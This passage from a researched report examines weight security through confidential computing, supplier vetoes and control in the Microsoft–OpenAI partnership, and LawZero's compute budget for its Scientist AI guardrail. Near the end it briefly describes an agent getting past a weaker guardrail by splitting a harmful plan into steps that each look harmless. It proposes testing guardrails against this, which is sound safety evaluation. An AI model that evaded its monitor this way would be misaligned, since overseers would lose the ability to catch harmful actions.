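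Secrecy helps only if the lab keeps the model's weights to itself. If it publishes them, anyone can build the agent. A supplier with a licence like Microsoft's could also run the model without having to steal the weights.

### Encryption and confidential computing

The simplest protection is to encrypt stored weights with a key that the lab controls. A stolen disk or copied file is then useless without the key. This works best if the lab keeps the key outside the provider's systems. But the weights normally have to be readable in memory while the model runs, and whoever controls the machine may be able to copy them from there.

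Confidential computing protects data during use. The model runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the hardware sealed off from the machine's operator. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that a TEE can hide a computation from the cloud provider and issue a signed statement, called an attestation, that it ran the customer's code. A lab could combine this with its own keys:

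1. The provider starts a TEE on its servers, with the lab's software inside.
2. The hardware signs an attestation that identifies the software.
3. The lab checks the signature and sends the key only if the software is the approved version.
4. The TEE decrypts the weights and runs the model.

This would be especially useful for a predictor. If the approved version includes the guardrail, the provider can't get a readable copy of the weights to run without the guardrail. The provider would still see how many chips the lab used and for how long.

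Google Cloud already offers confidential machines with Nvidia's H100 chips, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) measured a 4–8% drop in throughput (the work done per second) when language models ran on H100s in confidential mode. The loss shrank as the chips processed more text at once.

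Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that confidential computing reduced performance by only 1–3% when running models on the newer B200 chips, but by 30–40% with standard software not tuned for it. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor, so they have an interest in a low figure. For a lab that spends $5 million a year on servers, making up a 3% loss would cost about $155,000, and a 35% loss $2.7 million. A small lab without engineers who can tune the software could easily end up closer to the 35% loss.

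The slowdown may be greater in large training runs, which constantly send data among many machines. Asad and Grunseid tested a single machine and traced part of the slowdown to encrypting traffic between chips.

Physical access is the more serious problem. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device attached to a server's memory to extract secret keys. SecurityWeek reported that it works against the latest protections from Intel and AMD, and that an attacker can use the stolen keys to defeat Nvidia's confidential computing, because Nvidia's system relies on Intel and AMD processors. Intel and AMD published advisories.

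An attacker with stolen attestation keys can run a model outside the TEE and still pass the check. In the procedure above, the lab would accept the false attestation at step 3 and send the key that decrypts its weights. An outside hacker would struggle to reach a server in a guarded data centre, but the cloud provider owns the building. Confidential computing therefore protects much better against hackers and employees with only remote access than against a provider determined to take the weights. Even so, the provider would have to tamper with its own hardware on purpose, which is harder to explain away than an administrator looking at a file.

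Labs may also need to replace their current encryption. In early December 2026, US security agencies and eight companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, linked the appeals to recent advances in cryptography whose full significance was still unclear. This matters to a lab that stores weights with a supplier because someone could copy the encrypted files now and decrypt them later if the method that protects the key is broken.

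## When does a supplier's influence amount to a veto or to control?

A supplier has a veto if it can block a particular decision by a lab, and control if it can make the lab's decisions itself. Being able to see the lab's plans does not necessarily give it either power. Vetoes and control can be hard to tell apart, since a supplier that blocks enough of a lab's options may leave the lab with only one. Much of the evidence comes from *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the decision that ended a 15-month merger inquiry by the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The CMA blacked out many passages at the companies' request, including some that describe exactly what Microsoft could do.

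### Formal and practical vetoes

A supplier has a formal veto when a contract gives it the right to block a lab's decision. Even without that right, it has a practical veto if it can hurt the lab for going ahead.

| Power | Kind | What it can block | What the lab can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent right | Formal | A named decision, such as a sale or a change of legal structure | Anything the contract doesn't name |
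| Exclusivity | Formal | Buying compute, or selling models, through anyone else | Ask for a waiver |
| Right of first refusal | Formal | Choosing another supplier if the present one matches the offer | Leave if the supplier won't match |
| Parity clause | Formal | Offering a model elsewhere first or on better terms | Withhold the model from everyone |
| Withholding the next tranche | Practical | Work that depends on the money | Go ahead with other funding |
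| Delaying capacity | Practical | A training run or launch, while the delay lasts | Buy elsewhere, if the contract allows it |
| Hiring the staff | Practical | A decision that most employees oppose | Go ahead and rebuild the team |

A supplier with a consent right can charge more for its consent the more the lab wants the decision. If a new legal structure is worth $100 million to the lab, the supplier can ask for nearly all of that amount in return for its signature, even if the change costs the supplier nothing.

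Microsoft's exclusive rights worked as a veto when OpenAI wanted more data centres than Microsoft was building for it. OpenAI could pursue the Stargate Project because Microsoft waived part of those rights, for capacity mainly used in research and training. The project was a venture with SoftBank, Oracle and MGX that planned an initial investment of $100 billion.

A right of first refusal is narrower, but it could frustrate a nonprofit lab that cares about independence. Suppose the lab wants to move from a large cloud company that holds this right to a public supercomputing centre. If the cloud company matches the centre's offer, the lab has to stay, even though it wanted to leave for the sake of independence rather than better terms.

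Parity clauses can cover much more than release dates. In documents provided to FTC staff, one provider said it had sought equal timing for new models, as well as parity on features, prices, marketing and commissions for the lab's salespeople. In at least one partnership, the lab effectively couldn't release a model itself before launching it on its partner's cloud. If the provider needed six weeks to install the model, the lab's own customers would wait six weeks too. The lab could still withhold a model it considered unsafe, but it would have trouble testing a release on a few of its own customers first.

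Microsoft also had consent rights over some of OpenAI's commercial activities. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration didn't go ahead, and the other company apparently built its own product on OpenAI's API instead. OpenAI did make a deal to put ChatGPT features into Apple devices, and Microsoft seems to have been content with it. These examples suggest that OpenAI had to consider Microsoft's wishes before choosing partners, though they don't prove that Microsoft refused anything.

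A board seat gives a supplier less power than any of these, because the other directors can outvote its holder. An observer can attend meetings but not vote, so the supplier mainly gains early warning. Microsoft never used its right to appoint a director to OpenAI's nonprofit, and the 2023 agreements dropped that right. Reid Hoffman, a Microsoft director, also sat on OpenAI's board for more than three years, until March 2023. In at least one partnership that the FTC staff studied, the provider got advance notice of important decisions without needing a seat.

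Practical vetoes are harder to document. The CMA found that Microsoft had used its position as OpenAI's largest funder to exert considerable influence over OpenAI's commercial policy, and that its control of compute let it put significant pressure on OpenAI. An action by Microsoft, redacted in the published decision, had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. A supplier can also slow a lab down by delaying compute rather than refusing it, and outsiders can't easily tell a deliberate delay from an ordinary chip shortage.

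A supplier that hires a lab's staff can gain more than a veto. In March 2024, Microsoft hired a group of employees from Inflection AI, a chatbot developer, and made related arrangements with the company. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed the transaction as a merger before clearing it.

### November 2023: the board that could not keep its decision

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive by four votes to none. According to Piedmont Exedra, the directors relied partly on a report by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors, that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". The board had full legal authority to dismiss him. Microsoft had no vote and learned of the dismissal less than an hour before the public announcement.

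Microsoft announced on 19 November that it had hired Altman to run a new AI lab. The next day a large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to join him there unless the board reinstated him and resigned. On the morning of 21 November Microsoft confirmed publicly that it would hire anyone from OpenAI who wanted to come. That evening OpenAI announced Altman's return and a largely new board.

Atkins (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*, reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to the company, more than twice what it had invested in OpenAI. Nadella denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman.

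The offer was credible because employees who moved to Microsoft could have continued much of the same work. In an interview during the crisis, which the FTC staff quote, Nadella said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation". Microsoft also owned the computers on which OpenAI trained its models. At another company, the employees would have had to start again without OpenAI's models.

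The employees were at least as important. They organised the petition, and without them Microsoft would have had the models and the chips but few of the people who knew how to build the next model. Press reports at the time also described pressure from other investors, including Thrive Capital, which was due to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The planned sale gave many employees a financial reason to want Altman back. Like Microsoft, these investors had no power to remove the nonprofit's directors, and unlike Microsoft, they could not offer the staff OpenAI's models and computers.

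The CMA concluded that Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events". It found that Microsoft had very little direct contact with the board, and that Altman, the other executives and the staff each played an important part. But it accepted that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support. This reading of the evidence is reasonable, because the threat to leave came from the employees and Microsoft's offer made it much easier to carry out.

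Sutskever changed his vote because he feared that the instability would destroy OpenAI. The board kept its legal authority throughout and could have refused to reinstate Altman, but it would then have controlled a company with few employees left.

### Who chose the new board?

Evidence from Musk's lawsuit, *Musk v. Altman*, includes a text thread from 21 November in which Altman discussed candidates for new directors with Nadella and two other Microsoft executives, according to GeekWire. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to competitors. Neither joined the board. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella suggested, joined it later.

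Microsoft did not get everything it wanted. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, got the seat even though Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought he was "too risky". Altman had replied that he would accept Summers to save the deal and asked, "can you guys live with it?"

Nadella testified that Altman had started these discussions and that the board could have ignored Nadella's suggestions. Bret Taylor, who now chairs the nonprofit, testified that the outgoing directors technically appointed the new ones, according to California Insider. Both accounts suggest that Microsoft had no formal veto. But while Altman was negotiating his own return as chief executive, he asked Microsoft, his main supplier, whether it could accept the people who would supervise him. A charity's trustees would probably find that worrying even if the supplier had objected and been overruled.

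Musk's lawyer asked why none of Nadella's candidates had a background in safety. Nadella replied that he didn't think safety was the problem, and that OpenAI needed a board mature enough to keep it from blowing up. That was a sensible priority for an investor with $13 billion at stake, but it differed from the one in OpenAI's charter, which is to make sure that AGI benefits everyone.

*The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* (Meyer, 2023) describes the outcome of Sam Altman's firing as good for Microsoft, but that doesn't show that Microsoft caused it. *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance* (Jones, 2023) reports that Nadella, Microsoft's CEO, afterwards wanted changes in how OpenAI was run because "surprises are bad". Microsoft got the right to appoint a non-voting observer to the nonprofit's board in December 2023 and gave it up in July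 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership.

### 2025: Microsoft's signature on the restructuring

Microsoft had no right to block the board's decision in the 2023 crisis, but it did have the right to block OpenAI's later plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. OpenAI announced the plan in December 2024, saying it needed to raise capital on more conventional terms, and completed the change ten months later with Microsoft's agreement.

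The CMA redacted the exact right from its published decision but classed it as a type of financial investor protection. Investors often have such rights to stop a company from wiping out their claims by changing its structure. In October 2024, OpenAI told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use the restructuring to gain more influence over another matter, also redacted. The CMA replied in a footnote that the way Microsoft may have used the right was consistent with a high degree of influence.

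Microsoft could block OpenAI's restructuring but could not carry out one of its own. This veto was an ordinary protection that had become valuable because OpenAI badly wanted to restructure. Microsoft got its best terms from OpenAI in these negotiations, but it did not simply dictate them, since it also gave up its right of first refusal on compute.

The court record also shows that OpenAI's own management wanted to loosen the nonprofit's control more than three years before the restructuring, which complicates the idea that Microsoft pushed the nonprofit aside. According to the January 2026 order on FindLaw, Altman shared a restructuring plan with Microsoft in February 2022, one aim of which was to "remove" the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk". (US law doesn't allow a charity to operate for private interests.) A supplier's veto can do more harm to a charity's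 mission when the charity's managers want the same thing as the supplier, because nobody in the negotiations then has much reason to defend the mission.

### The CMA's three levels of control

UK merger law covers more than takeovers. It recognises three levels of control over another company's policy, which here means its strategic direction and its behaviour in the market:

- **Material influence** is the ability to affect policy, for example by vetoing proposals.
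- **De facto control** is the ability to determine policy in practice, without a majority of the votes.
- **De jure control** is a controlling interest, normally more than half of the votes.

The CMA can review a deal when one company first reaches any of these levels, and again when it moves to a higher one. No clear line separates material influence from de facto control. The CMA looks at votes, board seats, supply contracts and loans, and at how the relationship works in practice.

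Microsoft gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019, but the CMA saw no reason to investigate then because OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. The CMA looked at the partnership again in February 2023 and decided that Microsoft's influence had probably stayed at the same level. By the time it opened its inquiry in December 2023, the legal deadline for reviewing the 2019 deal had passed, so it could act only if Microsoft had since moved from material influence to de facto control.

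Microsoft conceded during the inquiry that it had been able to influence OpenAI materially since 2019. It risked little by conceding this, because the CMA could no longer act on that level of influence. OpenAI changed its position more sharply. In December 2023 it told the CMA that Microsoft had neither influence nor control, but by September 2024 it was describing Microsoft's hold over "five critical inputs" and giving examples of how Microsoft had used that hold. OpenAI may have become more candid, but it was also renegotiating its compute contract and planning to restructure, and it stood to gain from a regulator's attention to Microsoft.

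### How the CMA weighed the evidence

On governance, the CMA found that Microsoft had few formal rights. Internal documents showed that Microsoft was in regular contact with OpenAI's senior managers and had influence through its funding. But OpenAI had become less dependent on Microsoft's money. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia, and obtained a credit line from a group of banks. Its nonprofit board grew from four members to ten between December 2023 and January 2025, and Altman was the only executive among them.

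Supplying compute gave Microsoft more power over OpenAI. The CMA thought Microsoft could still use compute to exert a high degree of influence even after the January 2025 changes, which allowed OpenAI to use other suppliers in some cases. But the changes reduced OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft, and the CMA gave them a lot of weight in its final decision.

Microsoft's exclusive licence and consent rights over intellectual property suggested that it had influence over OpenAI, but OpenAI's own products suggested otherwise. In August 2023 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which Microsoft described as aimed directly at Microsoft's existing business customers. In 2024 OpenAI added features that worked with Google Drive, which competes with Microsoft's OneDrive.

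The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but could not determine its policy. It gave particular weight to cases in which OpenAI had acted against Microsoft's interests, such as by finding other investors and sources of compute. These cases are good evidence against full control but weaker evidence about vetoes, because a supplier may let a lab win many disputes and still block the few decisions that matter most to the supplier.

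The CMA did not decide whether the partnership harmed competition. It said explicitly that its lack of jurisdiction was not a finding that there were no competition concerns.

### Amazon, Google and Mistral

The CMA examined three other partnerships between cloud companies and AI labs in 2024. None went beyond its first stage.

| Partnership | Decision | Why the CMA took no further action |
|---|---|---|
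| Microsoft–Mistral AI | May 2024 | Microsoft had not gained material influence |
| Amazon–Anthropic | September 2024 | Anthropic's UK sales and the companies' combined share of supply were too small |
| Google–Anthropic | November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft had material influence, but had not moved up to de facto control |

When the CMA examined Microsoft's investment of only about €15 million in Mistral, a French lab, it identified compute commitments, distribution agreements and possible future collaboration as sources of influence. It took the same approach to OpenAI, asking whether an arrangement created a dependency that let the supplier influence or control the lab's commercial policy. Buying a lot of compute from a supplier was not enough by itself to meet that test.

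The CMA didn't need to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, because the deal didn't meet the size tests for review. Anthropic has grown enormously since then, so Amazon's first investment would probably not escape review on that ground today. The UK turnover threshold is now £100 million, and Anthropic would pass it if just 1% of its $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026 came from the UK.

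The Google decision has aged too, because it dealt with a much smaller investment and a much smaller cloud contract than the ones Anthropic signed in 2026. But Google's shares still carry no vote, and Anthropic still buys from several suppliers. As of early December 2026, the CMA does not appear to have reopened any of the four cases.

### Critics and defenders

A critic of the OpenAI decision can point out that it was too early to review Microsoft's influence in 2019, that the influence had not changed in 2023, and that it was too old to review by the end of that year. A supplier could therefore build up a high degree of influence over several years without the CMA ever examining its effect on competition. The problem is especially serious for young labs, which have few sales when they sign the contracts that later make them dependent.

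The timing of the final decision is also open to criticism. Microsoft announced looser terms on compute about six weeks before the CMA ruled, and the CMA relied "particularly" on recent changes of this kind, so it might have reached a different conclusion a few months earlier. Foxglove, a British campaign group, objected that the clearance came soon after the government had appointed a former head of Amazon's UK business as the CMA's interim chair. Nothing in the published reasoning suggests that the appointment affected the result, and there was substantial evidence on both sides.

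A defender of the CMA could answer that it had to judge the partnership as it stood. Microsoft also gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board during the inquiry, so the inquiry may have done some good even without a ruling. But OpenAI's growing need for compute probably explains more of the change in exclusivity than the inquiry does.

Melissa Holyoak, one of the two US FTC commissioners who partly dissented from the staff report, still thought it left "no doubt" that the suppliers play a significant role in shaping AI products and markets. She also suggested that future work examine whether contracts between these companies contain terms or design requirements that change what consumers see and restrict free speech. She was concerned about political censorship, but the same kind of clause could require a safety lab to change how its model answers questions.

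Ferguson, who wrote the other dissent, warned that hasty regulation could strangle the technology or drive it abroad. He also wanted the FTC to make sure that large technology companies "do not control AI innovators" as a way to weaken future competitors. The FTC now lists him as its chairman and Holyoak as a former commissioner. The Lexington Institute's *FTC Investigates AI Collusion* was more dismissive and called the staff report a "nothing-burger" with no disturbing findings.

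A clause that ties a model's release to a partner's schedule still restricts the lab, whether or not it harms the wider market.

### What *Musk v. Altman* decided

Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose with Microsoft's help, so his case was closer to a charity's concerns than the merger inquiries were. Earlier in the case, he alleged that Microsoft had made OpenAI "inextricably dependent" on its cloud, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

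Under California law, a company is liable for aiding and abetting a breach of fiduciary duty if it knows that someone's conduct is a breach and gives them substantial help. In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed two other claims against Microsoft but sent the aiding-and-abetting claim to trial. She found enough evidence for a jury to consider whether Microsoft knew of a breach. The evidence included the plan to remove the nonprofit from formal control, an email in which a Microsoft executive wondered what OpenAI's donors would think, and indications that Microsoft's executives knew about OpenAI's mission.

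The jury never decided whether Microsoft had aided a breach, because it found that Musk had sued too late. The nine jurors reached that unanimous verdict on 18 May 2026 after less than two hours of deliberation, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The verdict was advisory, but OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the judge accepted it. The court also dismissed the claim against Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). Musk had asked for $150 billion to go to a charitable trust and for the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure.

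Musk said he would appeal. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* predicts that an appeal will depend on a narrow legal point, such as when a reasonable person should have noticed that OpenAI had changed. The judge had also postponed competition claims to a second phase of the case. According to the January order, these include claims under the US laws on exclusive dealing and mergers, so an American court may still have to consider some of the questions the CMA left open.

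### Why a charity's trustee would ask a different question

A merger regulator asks who determines a company's commercial policy and whether a change in control could harm competition. A trustee has to ask whether the charity can still carry out its purpose, and may have reason to doubt this even when the regulator has no concerns.

If a supplier can block a nonprofit's decision to withdraw an unsafe model, it has power over the main thing the nonprofit exists to do. No merger authority would call that control if the nonprofit made fifty important decisions a year and the supplier could block only that one. For LawZero, giving a supplier the right to run the predictor without its guardrail could be more dangerous than giving it a seat on the board.

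The CMA had to look for an increase in Microsoft's influence, so a high level that had lasted since 2019 was not enough. To a trustee, influence that began on the first day of a contract is as serious as influence that grew later. A trustee should also worry about requests that the lab never makes. If the lab's managers expect the supplier to refuse a partnership or a publication, they may drop the idea, leaving no record of a veto.

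A supplier's influence can also bring a charity large benefits. Nadella told the court that the partnership had helped to create one of the largest nonprofits in the world, and the foundation's stake in OpenAI is worth a great deal. But GeekWire reported that, under cross-examination, he acknowledged he wasn't aware of any full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, or of any grants or research it had produced. The deal might be excellent for a charity that exists to give away money, but wealth is a poor substitute for decision-making power if the charity's purpose is to decide how a technology develops.

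Trustees have most of their power before the charity signs the contract, and few people can correct their mistakes afterward. In California, the attorney general can enforce a charitable trust, and so can people with a special interest in it, such as trustees and, according to the judge in Musk's lawsuit, donors. Musk tried to bring in the attorney general, Rob Bonta, as a fellow plaintiff, but the complaint listed Bonta as a defendant because he had not yet responded (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). A donor who sues alone may also find, as Musk did, that it is too late to challenge the change by the time it is obvious.

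## How much compute does a non-agentic AI nonprofit need, and what has LawZero secured?

A nonprofit that needs little compute can pay cash for it and refuse terms it dislikes. LawZero's needs could be small or very large, depending on whether it adapts an existing model or trains its own from scratch. It told The Globe and Mail in February 2026 that "the vast majority" of its spending was for compute. In September, Canada and Germany promised it up to C$300 million (about US$216 million). At plausible prices, the share of that money spent on compute would not quite pay for one training run of 10²⁶ operations, a size most of Anthropic's 2026 models did not reach.

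### What LawZero would use the compute for

Fortin (2026) reports in *ALL IN 2026* that LawZero hopes to use its predictor, Scientist AI, as a guardrail for other advanced AI models, to aid scientific discovery and to understand AI's risks. Before an agent acts, the guardrail would estimate the chance that the agent's proposed action will cause harm. LawZero planned to validate the approach on open-source models, according to Particle.news' *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to build non-agentic 'Scientist AI'*.

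Starting from an open model is far cheaper than training a new one. A standard approximation for language models is

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

where a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Take an open model with 70 billion weights that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. That training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If LawZero trained the same model on another 10 billion tokens to make it a guardrail, it would need about 4.2 × 10²¹, or 1,500 times less. At $2.50 for an hour on one GPU, and 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the extra training costs about $7,300, while the original training would cost nearly $11 million. Both figures cover a single run that works the first time.

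The cheaper guardrail, built on an open language model, doesn't fully test LawZero's idea, though. LawZero (2025) describes Scientist AI as moving "beyond human imitation", and an open language model has usually learned by imitating human text. Its developer may also have rewarded it for pleasing users, which LawZero wants to avoid. LawZero can use such a model to test whether its probability estimates catch dangerous actions, but will eventually have to train one from scratch to show that its own training method produces an honest predictor.

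Experiments could cost more than either kind of model. LawZero's main safety theorem concerns the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, and training one model gives little evidence about that probability. If 300 independent training runs all produced safe predictors, LawZero could be 95% confident that the probability was below about 1%, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. With 10²³ operations per run, enough to train a model with 7 billion weights on 2.4 trillion tokens, the 300 runs would cost about $52 million. LawZero would still have to argue that the result holds for larger models. Fewer or smaller runs would cost less but provide weaker evidence.

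The cost of running the predictor depends on how many people use it. Running a model takes roughly two operations per weight for each token. Each guardrail check needs at least two risk estimates, one with the action and one without. If the two together involve 10,000 tokens and the model has 70 billion weights, a check takes

2 × 70 billion × 10,000 = 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations

Chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train models, so the rate assumed here is only 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that rate, each check takes 14 seconds of one GPU's time and costs about one cent. A million checks a day would cost $3.5 million a year, which LawZero could afford. A hundred million a day would cost $355 million a year, more than the whole grant.

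Commercial labs face large running costs too. Evans (2026), in *22 February 2026*, relays a report by The Information that Anthropic expected to pay its cloud providers $100 billion for training and $80 billion for inference by 2029. Anthropic can charge its users for inference, but LawZero would have no such income from a free guardrail. If LawZero wanted many companies to use it, they would probably have to run it on their own computers, so many more organizations would have copies of the weights.

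### From donations to public money

LawZero launched in June 2025 with about $30 million. Its backers include the Future of Life Institute, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences, former Google chairman Eric Schmidt's research organisation, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Yoshua Bengio Launches Nonprofit to Develop Safe AI*. In August 2025 the Gates Foundation gave LawZero a grant for safety benchmarks and algorithms.

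The first public sign of government money for LawZero came in February 2026. On 14 February, Canada and Germany signed a declaration on AI cooperation. *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (Government of Canada, 2026) presents it as part of an effort to build "sovereign" AI capabilities, meaning ones that don't depend on foreign control. Five days later, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, disclosed that Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to become a "meaningful backer" of LawZero. *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported that LawZero wanted to grow to more than 200 staff but couldn't yet say how much money it was seeking. It had roughly 30 employees at the time, according to *Ottawa plans major investment in LawZero to support AI safety*, a summary of The Globe and Mail's reporting.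 The newspaper's source said the sum under discussion was more than $100 million, presumably Canadian.

On 16 September LawZero (2026) announced the two governments' joint commitment of up to C$300 million for a larger research team, computing infrastructure and a Berlin office. Because that figure is a maximum, LawZero can't safely sign a contract for the full amount of compute until it knows how much of the money will arrive and when. The governments don't appear to have published how they will split the cost, when they will pay or what conditions they attached.

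The sum isn't extraordinary by Canadian standards. The Globe and Mail noted that Ottawa had already committed about C$240 million to Cohere, a commercial AI company in Toronto. But if LawZero receives the full amount, the two governments will have supplied about 88% of the grant and the original $30 million combined. Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, writes that LawZero chose to be a nonprofit partly to protect itself from government as well as market pressure. The same article quotes Solomon's hope that the next generation of AI will be built "on Canadian terms". A minister could say that about any grant, and nothing suggests that Ottawa has tried to steer the research. But LawZero would have trouble replacing this money if the governments withdrew it.

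### The partnership with Hypertec and 5C

LawZero plans to set up dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada with Hypertec and 5C, two Canadian data centre companies. Fortin says this will be only part of LawZero's infrastructure, so it could also use other suppliers or machines in Europe. The companies don't appear to have published the number of chips, the price or the length of the contract.

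Hypertec and 5C already had a project with Mila, the Quebec AI institute where LawZero began. In September 2025, Mila announced a Sovereign AI Research Hub at Hypertec's campus in LaSalle, Montreal, with investment of up to $250 million (Mila, 2025). The hub is meant to give Canadian researchers and start-ups secure access to advanced computing. LawZero's machines might end up there, but that is a guess.

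A dedicated cluster gives LawZero reliable access because it doesn't have to queue behind other customers, but LawZero would probably have to pay for the machines even when they sit idle between experiments. It would be a fairly small customer even if it spent its whole compute budget with the two companies. The grant would buy about 60 million GPU-hours, enough to run about 2,300 GPUs continuously for three years, while Hypertec has described plans to deploy nearly 100,000 in Europe alone.

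### What C$300 million buys

LawZero has not published a budget, so the calculation needs several assumptions. Let *G* be the grant in Canadian dollars, *e* the value of a Canadian dollar in US dollars, *s* the share that goes on compute, *p* the price of a GPU-hour and *u* the useful operations a GPU performs each second. Then

GPU-hours = *G* × *e* × *s* / *p*

operations = GPU-hours × 3,600 × *u*

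With an exchange rate of 0.72, a compute share of 70% and the same price and speed as before, LawZero would have $151 million for compute:

300 million × 0.72 × 0.7 / 2.50 ≈ 60 million GPU-hours

60 million × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 9 × 10²⁵ operations

The 70% is a cautious reading of "the vast majority", and it would leave enough money for LawZero's hiring plans over three years. If an employee costs $150,000 a year and the staff grows steadily from 30 to 200, three years of salaries come to about $52 million, which is less than the $65 million (30%) left after compute. A fourth year with 200 people would cost another $30 million, so LawZero would need new donors by then or have to cut its compute.

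The result depends much more on the rental price than on the exchange rate. Bloomberg Government's *Canada Funds Quantum Firms to Keep Them From Flocking to US* (2025) converted C$92 million to US$66.8 million, and using that rate of 0.726 raises the result by less than 1%. A 25% discount on the rental price is plausible after SpaceX's price cut in November, and it would let LawZero buy a third more compute.

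The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | GPU-hours (millions) | Operations (× 10²⁵) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 8.7 |
| Canadian dollar at 0.726 | 61 | 8.8 |
| Price a quarter lower, about $1.88 | 81 | 11.6 |
| Price of $4.00 | 38 | 5.4 |
| 85% of the money on compute | 73 | 10.6 |
| 50% of the money on compute | 43 | 6.2 |
| 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second | 60 | 6.5 |
| Chips idle a fifth of the time | 60 paid for, 48 used | 7.0 |
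| Only C$200 million arrives | 40 | 5.8 |

Several of these could go wrong together. If only C$200 million arrived, half of it went on compute, and each GPU cost $4.00 an hour and performed 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, LawZero would get about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. With the full grant, 85% spent on compute and the lower GPU price, it would get about 1.4 × 10²⁶, seven times as much. LawZero can influence some of this. If a few engineers improved the software enough to raise the chips' useful speed by a quarter, that would add as much compute as another C$75 million of grant money.

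Newer chips do more operations per hour but also cost more to rent. A chip that is twice as fast and costs 60% more would give LawZero 25% more compute for the same money, provided the software ran equally well on it.

### How this compares with frontier models

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

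LawZero's 9 × 10²⁵ operations are at least in the same range as a commercial lab's individual training runs, which is better news for a nonprofit than the usual talk of ever-larger runs suggests. But 10²⁶ is a ceiling, and Kaplan didn't say how far below it each model was. A model that took 2 × 10²⁵ operations would use less than a quarter of LawZero's compute budget, while one close to the ceiling would exceed it. At the assumed price and speed, a run of exactly 10²⁶ operations takes 69 million GPU-hours and costs $174 million, or 80% of the entire grant.

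LawZero also couldn't expect the same number of operations to produce an equally capable model. Kaplan credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in model capabilities, and much of what Anthropic has learned about training is private, so LawZero would have to rely on published methods and its own discoveries. It wants to use a new kind of training, which has had much less tuning than the ordinary kind.

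A single run near 10²⁶ would be a bad use of the money for practical reasons as well. On 2,300 GPUs it would take almost three and a half years, by which time the model's design would be badly out of date. LawZero could finish sooner by renting far more chips for a few months, but suppliers have often preferred customers who commit for longer. Either way, it would have no compute left for the small experiments that show which design is worth scaling up, and it couldn't afford a second attempt if the run failed. If the run succeeded, LawZero couldn't pay to test the resulting predictor or run it as a guardrail.

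Commercial labs don't divide their compute this way. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI in 2024 put final training runs at about a tenth of its research compute. The same proportion would give LawZero about 9 × 10²⁴ operations for final runs. A budget along those lines might look like this:

- $17 million for one predictor trained from scratch with 10²⁵ operations, which would occupy all 2,300 GPUs for about four months;
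- $52 million for the 300 small runs that test how often training goes wrong;
- $11 million for three years of guardrail checks at a million a day;
- $71 million for other experiments, failed runs and guardrails built on open models.

A predictor of that size could still be useful, but it is uncertain whether it could supervise the strongest agents. Judging an action may be easier than planning it, in which case a smaller model could catch most harmful actions. But an agent with much more knowledge than its guardrail could also find a harmful plan made up of steps that the guardrail would individually classify as harmless. LawZero can test this before it pays for a large run by using guardrails of different sizes to monitor the same agent and measuring how many harmful actions each one misses. If the number of misses falls steeply as the guardrail grows, C$300 million will not be enough.

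## Where else can a nonprofit get compute, and what does each source ask in return?

A nonprofit that doesn't want a large cloud company as an investor can rent servers with donated cash or accept credits and chips as gifts. It can also apply for time on a public supercomputer, use commercial capacity that a government helps to finance, or buy machines, alone or with others. These sources usually leave a lab freer than a compute-for-equity deal does, but each gives someone a say in the lab's work, though it may be a donor or a government minister instead of a supplier.

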